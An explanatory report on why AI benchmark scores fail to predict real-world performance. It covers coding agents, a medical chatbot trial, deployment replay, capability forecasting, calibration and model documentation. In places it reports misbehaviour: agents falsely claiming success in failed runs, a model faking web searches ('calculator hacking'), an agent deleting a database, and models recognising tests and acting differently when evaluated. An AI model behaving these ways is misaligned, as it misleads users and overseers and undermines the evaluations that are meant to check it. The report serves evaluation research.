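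Conditions also affected the results. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that outside studies of the same tool found AUCs ranging from 0.47 (slightly worse than guessing) to 0.83.

Tests of coding agents can also measure the wrong outcome. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark, gives an agent a real bug report from an open-source project and runs automated tests on the agent's fix. The maintainers who decide which changes a project accepts require more than passing tests. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 fixes by AI agents without knowing who or what had written them. They also reviewed 47 human fixes that the projects had already accepted, and approved only 68% of those. METR therefore divided all the approval rates by 0.68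 to allow for the reviewers' strictness or inconsistency.

After this correction, the agents' success rates were still 24 percentage points lower on average than the automated tests indicated, and about half of the fixes that passed the tests would have been rejected. Some of these only had untidy code, but others broke something else or failed to solve the reported problem, so the tests had missed real failures.

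The agents had one attempt each and, unlike human contributors, no chance to respond to comments, so METR does not conclude that they were incapable of acceptable work. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, and the share of rejected fixes may be quite different for current models.

*Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (2026) uses the term "proxy displacement" for the mistake of treating a convenient measurement as if it were the thing people care about, without evidence that the two go together. It discusses 28 deployments in education, healthcare and software engineering. A collection of documented cases can't show how common the problem is, but these cover very different kinds of work.

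### Members of the public with a medical chatbot

A model can do well under the right conditions and by the right measure, and still be of little use to the people it is meant to help. The clearest evidence comes from a randomised trial by Bean, Payne and colleagues, *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, including one in which a student gets a sudden, very severe headache at the cinema. They agreed on the right course of action for each, on a five-point scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the medical conditions that might be relevant.

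The researchers then randomly assigned 1,298 adults in the UK to four groups. Three groups each had a language model to consult (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and people in the control group used whatever they normally would, mostly internet searches or their own knowledge. Each group gave 600 answers. The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
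|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model names one in conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant names one in the final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |
| Model alone chooses the right action | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| Participant chooses the right action | under 44.2% | under 44.2% | under 44.2% |

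The control group did better than the model users at naming a relevant condition. Its odds were 1.76 times as high, which implies a rate of up to about 48%. The groups did not differ significantly in choosing what to do, but with 600 answers per group, the trial could reliably detect only differences of about 8 percentage points or more, so the models may have helped a little.

The table shows performance dropping at two points. First, the models named a relevant condition less often in conversation than alone, partly because participants left out information. In 16 of 30 transcripts that the researchers read closely, the opening message gave only some of the important symptoms. Second, participants made poor use of the models' suggestions. The models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct. By comparison, 39% of the conditions in participants' final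 answers were correct, so participants were hardly able to pick out the good suggestions. The models' advice was also inconsistent. Two participants described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, but one was told to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the participants. The models working alone received the doctors' full text, and naming a single relevant condition counted as a success, which rewards long lists. The participants were also role-playing, and someone with a real headache might read the advice more carefully or might panic. None of this explains why the control group, which had no model, did at least as well as the participants who used one.

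Bean and colleagues also checked whether tests without human participants would have predicted the result. They collected 236 questions on the same conditions from MedQA, a benchmark of medical exam questions. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the questions for a scenario while fewer than 20% of its users answered that scenario correctly. The team then replaced the participants with a language model playing the patient. The simulated patients named a relevant condition 61% of the time, far more often than real people did, and they struggled with different scenarios. Their results also varied too little. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, all ten simulated patients chose the right action or all ten chose a wrong one. Since τ-bench relies on simulated customers, its designers have reason to check them against real ones.

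All three models are now obsolete. The researchers collected their data between August and October 2024, so the percentages should not be used to describe current chatbots. Bean and colleagues accept that newer models will do better on medical benchmarks, but consider it unclear whether their users will. The first loss is the most likely to have shrunk, because a better model may ask about symptoms that a patient forgot to mention. Greater medical knowledge alone would not have helped much, since the models working without users already named a relevant condition 95% of the time. Measuring how much has changed would require a new trial. The finding about method is more durable. Exam scores and simulated patients both gave misleading results, and the researchers learned this only by recruiting people.

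### The evaluation gap

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "evaluation gap" for the difference between a model's performance in tests before release and in the real world. More than 100 experts contributed to the report, including nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations. The report attributes the gap to three limitations of current testing.

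Test results don't always carry over to real use, partly because many benchmarks don't measure the ability they are named after. For instance, a model can find the right option in a multiple-choice question by a shortcut. Benchmark scores alone also don't reliably predict behaviour in use. In one study, language models that researchers had fine-tuned to sound warm made errors 10 to 30 percentage points more often than the original models, such as endorsing a conspiracy theory or giving unsafe medical advice, yet their benchmark scores were similar. Nor can anyone anticipate every way in which a model will fail. Putting a harmful request into the past tense, for example, was enough to get round some models' safety training. Some models can also tell tests from real use, and may behave differently in the two.

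The gap matters because companies and governments rely partly on these tests to decide whether a model is ready for release. According to *A five step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, a post on the OECD's AI policy site, experts and governments increasingly agree that the gap exists and needs closing soon. They agree less on how to close it. The three main proposals are to build tests from real usage, run trials in the settings where the model will be used, and release it gradually while monitoring the results.

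### Tests built from real usage

Testers can avoid sampling the wrong conditions by taking them from real use, as OpenAI does in the method described earlier, using a new model to replay recent conversations. Tests with invented prompts can show that a failure is possible, but testers can use replays to estimate how often users will see it.

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) compared such forecasts with what happened after release. It tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour over three releases, giving 60 forecasts, and found a correlation of 0.91 between forecast and actual rates on a logarithmic scale. This correlation is less impressive than it looks because some kinds of misbehaviour are always much more common than others, so a forecast of no change might also correlate well. For GPT-5.4, the replay forecast was closer to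 the actual rate than a no-change forecast for only 11 of the 20 kinds, and it was no better on average.

The replay was more useful when misbehaviour rates changed. It beat the no-change forecast for eight of the 11 kinds of misbehaviour whose rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. Across the releases, it correctly predicted the direction of such changes 84% of the time. These results are more relevant to a designer deciding whether to release a model, who mostly wants to know what will get worse.

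The largest error was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues traced this mainly to differences between their replay software and the real product. They calculate that with a perfect replay, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. For this product, then, flaws in the replay caused more forecast error than changes in what users asked.

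Recreating the original environment is harder for agents, which may run hundreds of commands on files and websites that have since changed. The researchers had a second language model imitate the tools' responses, and gave it the original conversation, the matching version of the code, a database of past responses and read-only access to network services. A third model was then shown a real run and an imitated one and asked which was real. It chose the imitation 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing, compared with 11.6% when the second model had none of these aids.

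A replay also stops after the model's next reply, so it can't show what the user does with that reply, which is where many participants in the Oxford trial went wrong.

### Trials in the intended setting

A field trial tests the model where it will be used, with the people who will use it. Unlike a general test, it can show whether the model suits a particular deployer. Epic's second sepsis tool, released in 2022, is a good example, although it isn't a foundation model either. Wong and colleagues followed it through 227,091 patient visits in four American health systems, each of which had first tuned the tool on data from its own past patients.

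| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Alert threshold that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Share of flagged patients who developed sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

The new tool did better than the old one at every site, and its AUCs were in line with or above the 0.83 to 0.86 that Epic had found, except in Michigan. But a hospital could not have used another site's alert threshold. Emory's threshold of 37 would have caught fewer than 60% of cases at the Michigan hospital, while Michigan's threshold of 14 would have caused many more false alarms at Emory.

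The 60% figure excludes patients who developed sepsis within an hour of arrival and before a blood count was available, because the tool's scores are unreliable that early. In Michigan, these patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases, so the tool caught at most 0.6 × 0.7 = 42% of the total.

A live trial can also change the outcomes it measures. If an alert prompts early treatment that prevents sepsis, the alert counts as a false alarm. Hospitals can avoid this by first running a tool silently, so that nobody sees its scores, as these four did with the old version once the new one was in place. But a silent run can't show how staff respond to alerts. To find out whether patients benefit, a hospital would have to compare wards or patients with and without the tool, preferably assigned at random. Wong and colleagues measured the accuracy of the predictions, not whether the alerts saved lives.

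The Oxford researchers collected all their data in under eight weeks and paid each participant £2.25, or about £2,900 in total. A company about to offer medical advice to millions of people could easily afford that, although cost is the usual objection to such trials. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes that realistic evaluations are often slow and expensive, and that few involve a representative number of people, which is true of hospital trials. Publishing the Oxford results took much longer than collecting the data, so the models were already out of date when the results appeared, but a developer that runs its own trial before release doesn't have to wait for a journal.

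### Gradual release and monitoring

Some failures are too rare for any trial or replay to find. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations. In a service with 100 million conversations a day, it would occur ten times a day.

The company running the service could release the model gradually, starting with 1% of its users. After a month without a catastrophe, it could be 95% confident that the true rate was below about one in 10 million. At the rate in the example, though, it could expect one catastrophe every ten days, or about three in the first month.

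Monitoring can also detect change over time, which a test on a single date can't. Williams and colleagues found that the rate of a misbehaviour often varied more while one model was in service than between that model and the next. Some of this variation probably came from OpenAI updating the model's instructions and making other adjustments, but users would have noticed it whatever the cause. A forecast made before release may therefore be out of date within weeks.

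However, a monitor can count only the failures it can detect. OpenAI can search its own conversations for calculator hacking because the evidence is in the text. A medical chatbot's logs would not show that a user with a brain haemorrhage read the correct advice but stayed at home. To find out, the company would have to follow up with users or obtain hospital records. Bengio and colleagues report that a lack of incident reporting and monitoring already makes it hard to judge how well companies manage risks.

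Counting failures also doesn't show whether people are better off with the model than without it. In the Oxford trial, more than half of the people using a model chose the wrong course of action, but the control group did no better. A company can make such a comparison during a gradual release by choosing at random who gets the model first and asking both groups how they fared.

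## Predicting success on an untested task

Trials, replays and monitoring all require someone to run the model on the intended use. If nobody has tried that use, a deployer has to forecast success from existing tests. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) defines predictability as the extent to which people can anticipate outcomes such as a system's performance and safety. It describes six self-driving systems that each average 62.5% on roads that vary in how winding and how foggy they are. One system's success depends almost entirely on the bends, so its operator can restrict it to roads it handles well, while another's successes and failures follow no simple pattern.

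A forecast made before the model starts a task can prevent a robot from being used in a kitchen where it is likely to fail. A confidence estimate produced after the task is too late to prevent a dropped mug or a mistaken email, but it can still prompt someone to check a diagnosis before the patient sees it.

### Demands and abilities

In *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks*, Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026) compare predicting success on an untested task to predicting a high jump. Knowing that an athlete has cleared 85% of her attempts is little help without knowing how high the bars were. If she reliably clears two metres but nothing higher, it is easy to predict that she will fail at three.

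Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, apply this idea to language models in four steps:

1. They rate each question on 18 scales, which run from 0 (no demand) to 5 or more. Eleven scales cover cognitive abilities such as logical reasoning, and five cover fields of knowledge. The other two cover how unusual the question is and how long it would take a competent person. A nineteenth number records how hard the answer is to guess. GPT-4o did the rating, for 16,108 questions from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks.
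2. They run a model on all the questions. The study covered 15 models, from OpenAI's old Babbage to its o1.
3. They fit a curve of success against demand for each ability. For natural science, they use only the questions on which no other demand is higher than the natural science demand. The model's ability is the level at which the curve passes through 50%. For Meta's Llama-3.1-405B, that was 4.3.
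4. They rate a new question on the same scales and compare its demands with the model's abilities.

In one sample question, every A is a B, some Bs are Cs, no C is a D and every D is an E, and the model must work out how A relates to E. The suggested ratings are 4 for logical reasoning and 0 for understanding other minds. Another sample question is a classic psychology test in which Sally leaves a marble in a basket, Anne moves it to a box while Sally is away, and the model must work out where Sally will look. It might rate 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning.

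Suppose a model has an ability of 5 in logic and 2 in understanding other minds, and that its curves have the form

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(ability − demand)))

The forecast is 73% for the logic question and 12% for the one about Sally. A forecast based on the model's average score would have been the same for both.

### How accurate the forecasts are

To use all the ratings at once, Zhou and colleagues trained an assessor, a separate model that predicts whether another model will succeed. Their assessor is a random forest, which combines many decision trees, and its only inputs are the 19 numbers. They compared it with two assessors that use the question's text: a random forest that uses standard word vectors, and a fine-tuned language model with 8 billion parameters. The table shows each assessor's AUC, which here is the probability that it predicts a higher chance of success on a question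 the model gets right than on one it gets wrong. The figures are averages over the 15 models, with more weight on the more accurate ones.

| What was new to the assessor | Demand ratings | Word vectors | Fine-tuned language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions from familiar tasks | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| Whole tasks | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| Whole benchmarks | 0.75 | 0.48 | 0.69 |

On familiar tasks, the ratings did no better than the fine-tuned model, but training took four seconds instead of 300 hours. The ratings had a clear advantage on unfamiliar benchmarks, where the word vectors did slightly worse than guessing.

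An AUC of 0.75 still means the assessor puts one pair in four in the wrong order. The drop was also larger for models that reason at length before answering, as most leading models now do. For o1, the AUC fell from 0.85 on familiar tasks to 0.71 on new benchmarks, while for GPT-4o it fell only from 0.88 to 0.83. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to their question set, which has few questions hard enough to make the best models fail.

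Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary of the work after its publication in Nature, reports about 88% accuracy in predicting how GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-405B perform on new tasks. For comparison, forecasting success on every question would have been right 71% of the time for GPT-4o and 84% for o1. The 88% closely matches the AUCs for GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-405B on familiar tasks in the 2025 preprint (0.88 and 0.87), so it may be an AUC rather than the share of forecasts that were correct, and it probably overstates how well the method works on unfamiliar benchmarks.

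### Criticisms and extensions

*Tracking AI progress across 18 cognitive dimensions*, an independent analysis of results for 21 models, found that the best ones had passed level 5 on every scale. But no question in the first version of the test is rated above 5, so the test can show that these models are strong but not where their limits are.

According to the analysis, ability scores can also mislead when a model's abilities are uneven. For example, a model with an ability of 6 in mathematics and 1 in natural science will probably fail a question that demands level 4 in mathematics and level 3 in natural science, because it doesn't know the science. Since mathematics is the higher demand, the method counts this as a failure in mathematics and leaves the question out of the natural science estimate. The assessor avoids some of this problem because it receives all the ratings together, but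 a deployer who reads only the ability profile could draw the wrong conclusion.

Another worry is that the method is circular, because a language model rates the questions used to test language models. Prunty and colleagues reply that the rater only applies written criteria devised by human experts. When Zhou and colleagues checked GPT-4o's ratings, they found an average correlation of 0.86 with ratings that five people had agreed on. This shows that GPT-4o applies the scales much as people do, but not that the scales describe what makes a question hard for a model. The best evidence for that is the accuracy of the forecasts.

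The original scales cover only text. Prunty and colleagues adapted the approach to office work by asking 410 employees in six occupational areas how much each of 18 abilities matters for their tasks, then matching the answers with profiles of six AI systems. An ability can be essential to a job even if the job needs only a little of it, so the resulting scores don't show whether a system is good enough. Prunty and colleagues recommend using the scores to choose which tasks to pilot. To make the scales' levels easier to interpret, *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) ties them to estimates of how many people in the world could answer each question.

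### Forecasts for coding agents

An agent's success also depends on the scaffold that connects the model to its tools. *Agent Psychometrics* (Ge, Kryvosheieva et al., 2026) therefore gives the model and the scaffold separate abilities and puts their sum into the same formula, with the task's difficulty in place of the demand. It estimates the difficulty from the task's description, existing code, tests and a reference solution.

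The table gives AUCs for some of the forecasts. The simple baseline uses only averages, such as each agent's overall success rate. The upper bound comes from a version fitted to the results it had to predict.

| What was new | Benchmark | Simple baseline | Forecast | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairing of model and scaffold | SWE-bench Verified | 0.85 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| Tasks | SWE-bench Verified | 0.72 | 0.84 | 0.95 |
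| Whole benchmark | SWE-bench Pro | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.91 |

As with the demand scales, the forecasts are worst on an entirely new benchmark, which is where a deployer most needs them. A deployer would also have less information than the researchers did, because a company with a new bug doesn't have the reference solution. When the forecasts used only the description of the problem, the AUC for new tasks on SWE-bench Verified was 0.79.

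An assessor for a new model usually has to be trained on many of that model's results, which can be expensive to collect. *100 instances is all you need* (2024) describes a method that needs far fewer. The tester runs the new model on a small set of reference questions, and an assessor trained on many other models uses those results and the features of the next question to predict whether the new model will answer it correctly. On familiar data, this worked about as well as assessors trained on far more results from the model itself. Every assessor in the study became significantly less accurate on unfamiliar data.

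Some developers use assessors to monitor an agent's runs and stop those that are going wrong. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) warns that such a monitor can appear skilful just by identifying hard tasks. A forecast based on the task alone can reach an AUC of 0.84, within the range reported for monitors that watch the run. Knowing that a task is hard helps a deployer decide whether to assign it, but not whether to interrupt a particular attempt.

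An agent's own confidence can have the same weakness. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) measured the confidence of two small agents in a simulated household, before they had been trained to judge their own chances. In the first few steps, their confidence distinguished easy tasks from hard ones with an AUC of about 0.83. It was worse at distinguishing successful from failed runs of the same task, with an AUC of 0.65 over all steps. A rule based only on the number of steps taken did better, with an AUC of 0.75 for one agent and 0.68 for the other.

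### Whether similar models agree about an input

Researchers at MIT and elsewhere have developed a method that needs no results from the new task. It applies to foundation models that turn an input, such as a photograph, into a list of numbers called a representation, which other software then uses for particular tasks. Park, Julistiono and colleagues (2023), in *Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation for Embedding Models*, call the representation of an input reliable if the software built on it gets that input right, on average, across many tasks. They estimate this by checking whether several similar models represent the input consistently:

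1. A designer trains several models that differ slightly from one another.
2. Each model represents the new input and a shared set of reference inputs.
3. For each model, the software finds the reference inputs whose representations are closest to that of the new one.
4. It counts how many of these neighbours the models have in common.

An input's neighbours provide a common frame of reference for comparing different models' representations, whose numbers can't be compared directly. MIT's *How to assess a general-purpose AI model’s reliability before it’s deployed* (2024) gives the example of models that arrange their inputs on a sphere. One model may put cats near the south pole and another may put them in the northern hemisphere, although both group cats together. A new photograph's representation is probably reliable if every model places it among the same cats, and probably unreliable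 if one places it among cats and another among cushions.

Such disagreement is a useful warning because underspecification can leave models with the same score on ordinary tests but different defects. But models can also agree and all be wrong. If they all learned about cows from pictures of fields, they might all represent a cow on a beach as similar to horses. The mathematical guarantee from Park and colleagues therefore requires a neighbour that is reliable as well as consistently close. They also prove a partial converse, that an input with no consistent neighbours is either unlike the training data or unreliable.

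A model may handle an unfamiliar input well, as CLIP did with sketches, so a deployer who rejected everything unfamiliar would lose those successes. In the team's classification experiments, consistency was positively correlated with later performance on both familiar and unfamiliar data, while the older measures often had negative correlations. The experiments do not show whether the method can predict success when a robot or an agent acts over many steps.

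Training several large models is expensive. In an extended version of the paper, Park and colleagues instead make slightly different copies of one model by adding random noise to its parameters. This is much cheaper, but a deployer who only rents access to a model can't do it.

### When to pass a case to a person

A deployer can also use the model's own confidence, by having it abstain from cases below some threshold and pass them to a person. Let p be the probability that the model is right, L the cost of a mistake and r the cost of a person's review. If the reviewer catches every mistake, letting the model act alone is cheaper when

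(1 − p) × L < r, or p > 1 − r/L

If a mistake costs $20 and a review costs $5, the model should act alone only when p is above 75%.

This works only if the model is well calibrated, so that its stated confidence is close to p. Even good calibration is not enough, because a model that is right 80% of the time and always reports 80% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but any threshold will send either all or none of its cases to a person. Rabanser and colleagues found a milder version of this problem in software agents.

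Good calibration on a broad test can also hide large errors on one kind of question. In *General Decision Models*, Duan, Lin and colleagues (2026) examined models that choose from a list of allowed outcomes without writing any text. Jev, a commercial model of this kind, was right on 78% of 10,938 varied questions. Its confidence was off by about 5 percentage points on average, less than that of any ordinary language model in the comparison.

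The team then wrote 100 questions with exactly known probabilities. An invented example is a question about the colour of a ball drawn unseen from a bag of 36 red, 24 blue, 21 green and 19 white balls. Jev picked the most likely outcome every time, but gave it an average probability of 89%, when the true average was 36%. On another 100 questions, which required it to use a clue, it picked the most likely outcome 67% of the time. In both sets, four language models that reasoned before answering gave the most likely outcome a probability within one percentage point of the truth, on average.

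Jev's 89% may partly reflect its confidence that red is the best choice, and it almost certainly is. The error does no harm if a deployer only wants the best choice. With the costs above, however, 89% exceeds the 75% threshold, so Jev would act without review. If it was right only 36% of the time, its mistakes would cost an average of 0.64 × $20 = $12.80 per case, compared with $5 for a review.

Jev's accuracy on single decisions also poorly predicted its success on longer tasks. On τ-bench's retail and airline tasks, an agent run by an ordinary language model succeeded 78% of the time. When Jev chose each action and the same language model filled in the details, the success rate fell to 66%.

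### Confidence on unfamiliar inputs

Calibration is measured as an average over a mix of conditions, so it can fail when the mix changes. Suppose a medical model assigns 90% confidence to every diagnosis, but is right in 94% of familiar cases and 54% of unfamiliar ones. If nine out of ten test cases are familiar, it is right 90% of the time and looks perfectly calibrated. In a clinic where half the cases are unfamiliar, it is right only 74% of the time. Referring cases with confidence below 85% to a doctor would catch none of the unfamiliar ones, because the model assigns them 90% confidence too.

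Assessors also become less accurate on unfamiliar tasks. In the study by Zhou and colleagues, the fine-tuned language model's forecasts were off by an average of 4 percentage points on familiar tasks and 12 on new benchmarks. For the assessor that used demand ratings, the error rose from 1 point to 4. Before relying on a threshold, a deployer should therefore have people check a random sample of the cases above it, including some that differ from the test data.

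An agent's own report on a finished task also needs checking. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) analysed 9,876 runs on a successor to τ-bench. In the settings where only the agent could change the records, it claimed success in 45% to 48% of failed runs. In a telecoms setting where the simulated customer could also act, the share was 3%. Language models that judged the records of the runs were poor at spotting the false claims (AUCs of at most 0.65) and seemed to be swayed by confident closing messages. A simple detector based on word frequencies reached 0.83. Where possible, it is safer for the deployer's software to check the result directly, for example by looking up whether the booking exists.

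### How people generalise from a few answers

Most users have no assessor, so they try a few questions and guess what else the model can do. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) describe this guessing with a human generalization function, which gives a person's belief that a model will answer one question correctly after seeing its answer to another.

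In a survey based on 79 benchmark tasks, participants estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, saw how it had answered a different question, and could then revise their estimate. The survey produced 18,972 examples. Most randomly chosen pairs of questions led to no revisions, so the researchers used BERT, a small language model, to find pairs that were more likely to produce them. According to BERT's predictions, people revise their estimates more often after seeing a wrong answer than after seeing a right one.

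Some of people's revised expectations were reasonable but wrong. Llama-2, a Meta model with 70 billion parameters, correctly worked out which position a footballer was playing after several swaps. People then expected it to answer an almost identical question about another player, but it failed.

This kind of mistake can make a more capable model less useful. In an example from the paper, one model can do only arithmetic, while a second can also do multivariable calculus but not the easier single-variable kind. After trying both, a user may give the first model only arithmetic but trust the second with all mathematics. If arithmetic and the two kinds of calculus come up equally often, the first model answers every question it is given correctly, while the second answers only two-thirds correctly.

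To see whether real models had this problem, Vafa and colleagues compared the performance of eight of them with people's expectations, as predicted by BERT. Let b be the expected probability of a correct answer, y be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and α the weight on wrong answers. The score is

average of [y × b + α × (1 − y) × (1 − b)] / average of [y + α × (1 − y)]

A user who needs to be 50% sure before relying on the model corresponds to α = 1, and one who needs to be 99% sure corresponds to α = 99. GPT-4 had the best score of the eight models at 50% (0.569) but the worst at 99% (0.379), where the much smaller Alpaca had the best (0.392).

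All eight models are now obsolete, so the ranking is only of historical interest. It was also weaker evidence than it sounds, because the gap at 99% was tiny and the researchers estimated the scores from only 500 pairs of questions. When α is large, the score is close to the average of 1 − b over the questions the model got wrong, so it measures how doubtful people were about those questions on average, regardless of how many there were. People were slightly less suspicious of GPT-4's mistakes than of Alpaca's, but GPT-4 could still have done less harm in total by making fewer mistakes.

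People's expectations have probably changed too, now that so many of them use these models. A new version of the experiment could let participants ask a current model more than one question and choose which tasks to give it. Researchers could then count the serious mistakes that result.

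## What transparency about capabilities requires

A deployer who has neither an assessor nor trial results depends on what the designer publishes. Transparency about capabilities means giving others enough information to judge whether a model will work in their conditions. After reading the designer's account, a call centre manager should be able to decide whether to try an agent, which requests to give it, and what her staff should keep checking.

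Publishing a model's code or weights (the numbers it learned in training) lets outsiders run tests but doesn't give them any results. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies out of 100 for how much they disclose about their main models. Of the five companies that had released their models' weights, IBM and AI21 Labs averaged 81, while DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba averaged 30.

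Explaining a single output doesn't meet the definition either. A customer who learns why an agent refused her refund still doesn't know how often it wrongly refuses refunds. The explanation may also be unreliable if it comes from the model, as when Replit's agent said it had deleted a database because it panicked.

A benchmark score is an average over one mix of conditions, so it can hide limits, as LIBERO-PRO's totals did. Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI*, a guide for policymakers, suggests asking what exactly someone is claiming, what they tested, and what evidence connects the two. In its example, solving problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad does not establish that a system has expert-level mathematical reasoning, which also takes common sense and adaptability.

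### What a useful statement contains

A designer's statement about what a model can do should have five parts:

1. The conditions tested, and where the test cases came from.
2. The success rate in each condition, with the number of runs and the uncertainty.
3. Known failures, in enough detail for a deployer to recognise them.
4. Relevant conditions that nobody tested.
5. The exact version of the model, with its instructions, settings and tools.

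The fourth part is easy to leave out. If a report doesn't mention Spanish, readers can't tell whether the model did well in Spanish, did badly or was never tested in it. The fifth part matters because a success rate depends on the whole system, not only the model. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) points out that a test also measures the prompt format, the settings and the software around the model.

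### Rewriting a claim

Suppose a company advertises that its customer service agent "resolves 90% of requests". The reader can't tell which requests are included, what counts as resolved, or whether the other 10% have anything in common. A better statement might read as follows (all details and figures are invented):

- System: version 3.2 of the agent, with tools for reading accounts, changing plans and issuing credits of up to $50.
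- Test: a random sample of 1,000 written requests from customers of one American broadband company in October 2026. The agent handled each request once. A request counts as resolved if the account ends in the correct state and the customer doesn't raise the matter again within a week.
- Known failures: when a message contains two linked requests, such as moving house and changing plan, the agent often completes the first and reports that it has done both.
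- Not tested: phone calls, languages other than English and Spanish, accounts with more than one holder, and conversations of more than 20 messages.

| Condition | Requests | Resolved | Success rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Billing question in English | 600 | 582 | 97% | 95% to 98% |
| Change of plan in English | 200 | 180 | 90% | 85% to 93% |
| Single request in Spanish | 100 | 84 | 84% | 76% to 90% |
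| Two linked requests | 100 | 54 | 54% | 44% to 63% |
| **All** | **1,000** | **900** | **90%** | |

The advertisement was accurate, but a deployer can do much more with the table. Suppose that at another broadband company, the four kinds of request make up 30%, 20%, 20% and 30% of the total. The manager can expect a success rate of

0.3 × 97% + 0.2 × 90% + 0.2 × 84% + 0.3 × 54% ≈ 80%

The agent's success rate on phone calls is unknown, so if a tenth of her customers phone instead of writing, the overall rate could be from 72% to 82%. She could also have staff handle the linked requests. The agent would then resolve about 91% of its remaining written requests, and she would avoid most of the false reports of completed work.

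This table requires no more runs than the original 90% figure. The designer only has to sort the results by condition and publish them. It would take more runs to narrow the interval for linked requests, which is almost 20 points wide.

### Model cards

The standard form for such statements is the model card, which Mitchell and colleagues proposed in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018). They wanted people to compare models by their results for each subgroup before choosing one. Their card has nine sections, several of which match parts of the list above. According to *Aspirations and Practice of Model Documentation* (2022), "intended use" includes uses that are out of scope but easy to confuse with the intended ones. "Factors" covers the groups of people, instruments and surroundings that affect performance, and "quantitative analyses" gives results for each factor and for combinations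 of factors. A designer who filled in these sections carefully would describe much of the model's limit.

*What's documented in AI?* (2024), a study of 32,000 model cards, found that only 26.9% of completed evaluation sections mentioned performance results at all. It also found that completed sections tend to give one figure for a whole test set. The study contrasts this with medicine, where the US Food and Drug Administration requires clinical trial results broken down by sex, race and age.

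The model card also fits foundation models badly. Mitchell and colleagues' two sample cards described single-purpose models, one that detects smiles and one that detects toxic comments. The designer of a smile detector can list the relevant factors, such as age and lighting, on one page, but the designer of a general-purpose agent would need a different list for each use.

### A frontier system card

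Large developers now publish system cards, which cover the model together with its safeguards and often run to hundreds of pages. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, has more than 200 pages. Both names refer to the same model, with stricter or looser safeguards.

The card is precise about what Anthropic tested. Unless otherwise noted, the results come from the final version of the model, and each section identifies the set of safeguards in place. The card also gives the model's knowledge cutoff as June 2026, a limit that deployers can use directly.

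It reports some other limits just as specifically. When answering factual questions from memory, the model declined less often than its predecessor and gave more right answers and more wrong ones. Its safeguards still block some harmless requests. Anthropic also discusses external validity more plainly than most designers do. It tested whether the model could run a manipulative influence campaign and classified the result as inconclusive, partly because the targets were simulated rather than human.

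The card is less helpful about ordinary work. Its introduction states that "Output quality varies by language", and a later section reports two multilingual benchmarks. The capabilities chapter is about 40 pages long, and most of its headings are names of benchmarks or fields. A deployer can look up OSWorld 2.0 or HealthBench, but no heading covers conditions that Anthropic left untested. The card describes the training data in general terms (public web pages, public and private datasets, and text generated by other models), so outsiders can't work out which tasks were new to the model.

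The card has this emphasis because much of it concerns whether the model could help someone build a weapon or break into a computer. For that question, testers want to know the model's capability, meaning what it can do at least sometimes under favourable conditions. A deployer mostly needs to know how reliable the model is. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has the same emphasis, since its capability headings cover biology and chemistry, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement.

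Launch announcements don't supply the missing information. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), which presented the next version in November, reports that the model formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours and designed three working electronic devices from scratch. These are impressive capabilities, but individual successes don't show how often the model succeeds. An engineer who wants a fourth device would need to know how many designs failed.

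System cards now also have to deal with models that recognise tests. OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra discusses what its alignment tests show about generalisation and how test awareness limits those tests. The blogger cheema (2026) examined the November card for Mythos 5.2 in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*. In 43% of transcripts from one set of behavioural tests, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic's tools indicated that the model internally treated the situation as a test and that this affected something it did. According to cheema, the card gives little or no estimate of how much the model's behaviour changed, or in which direction.

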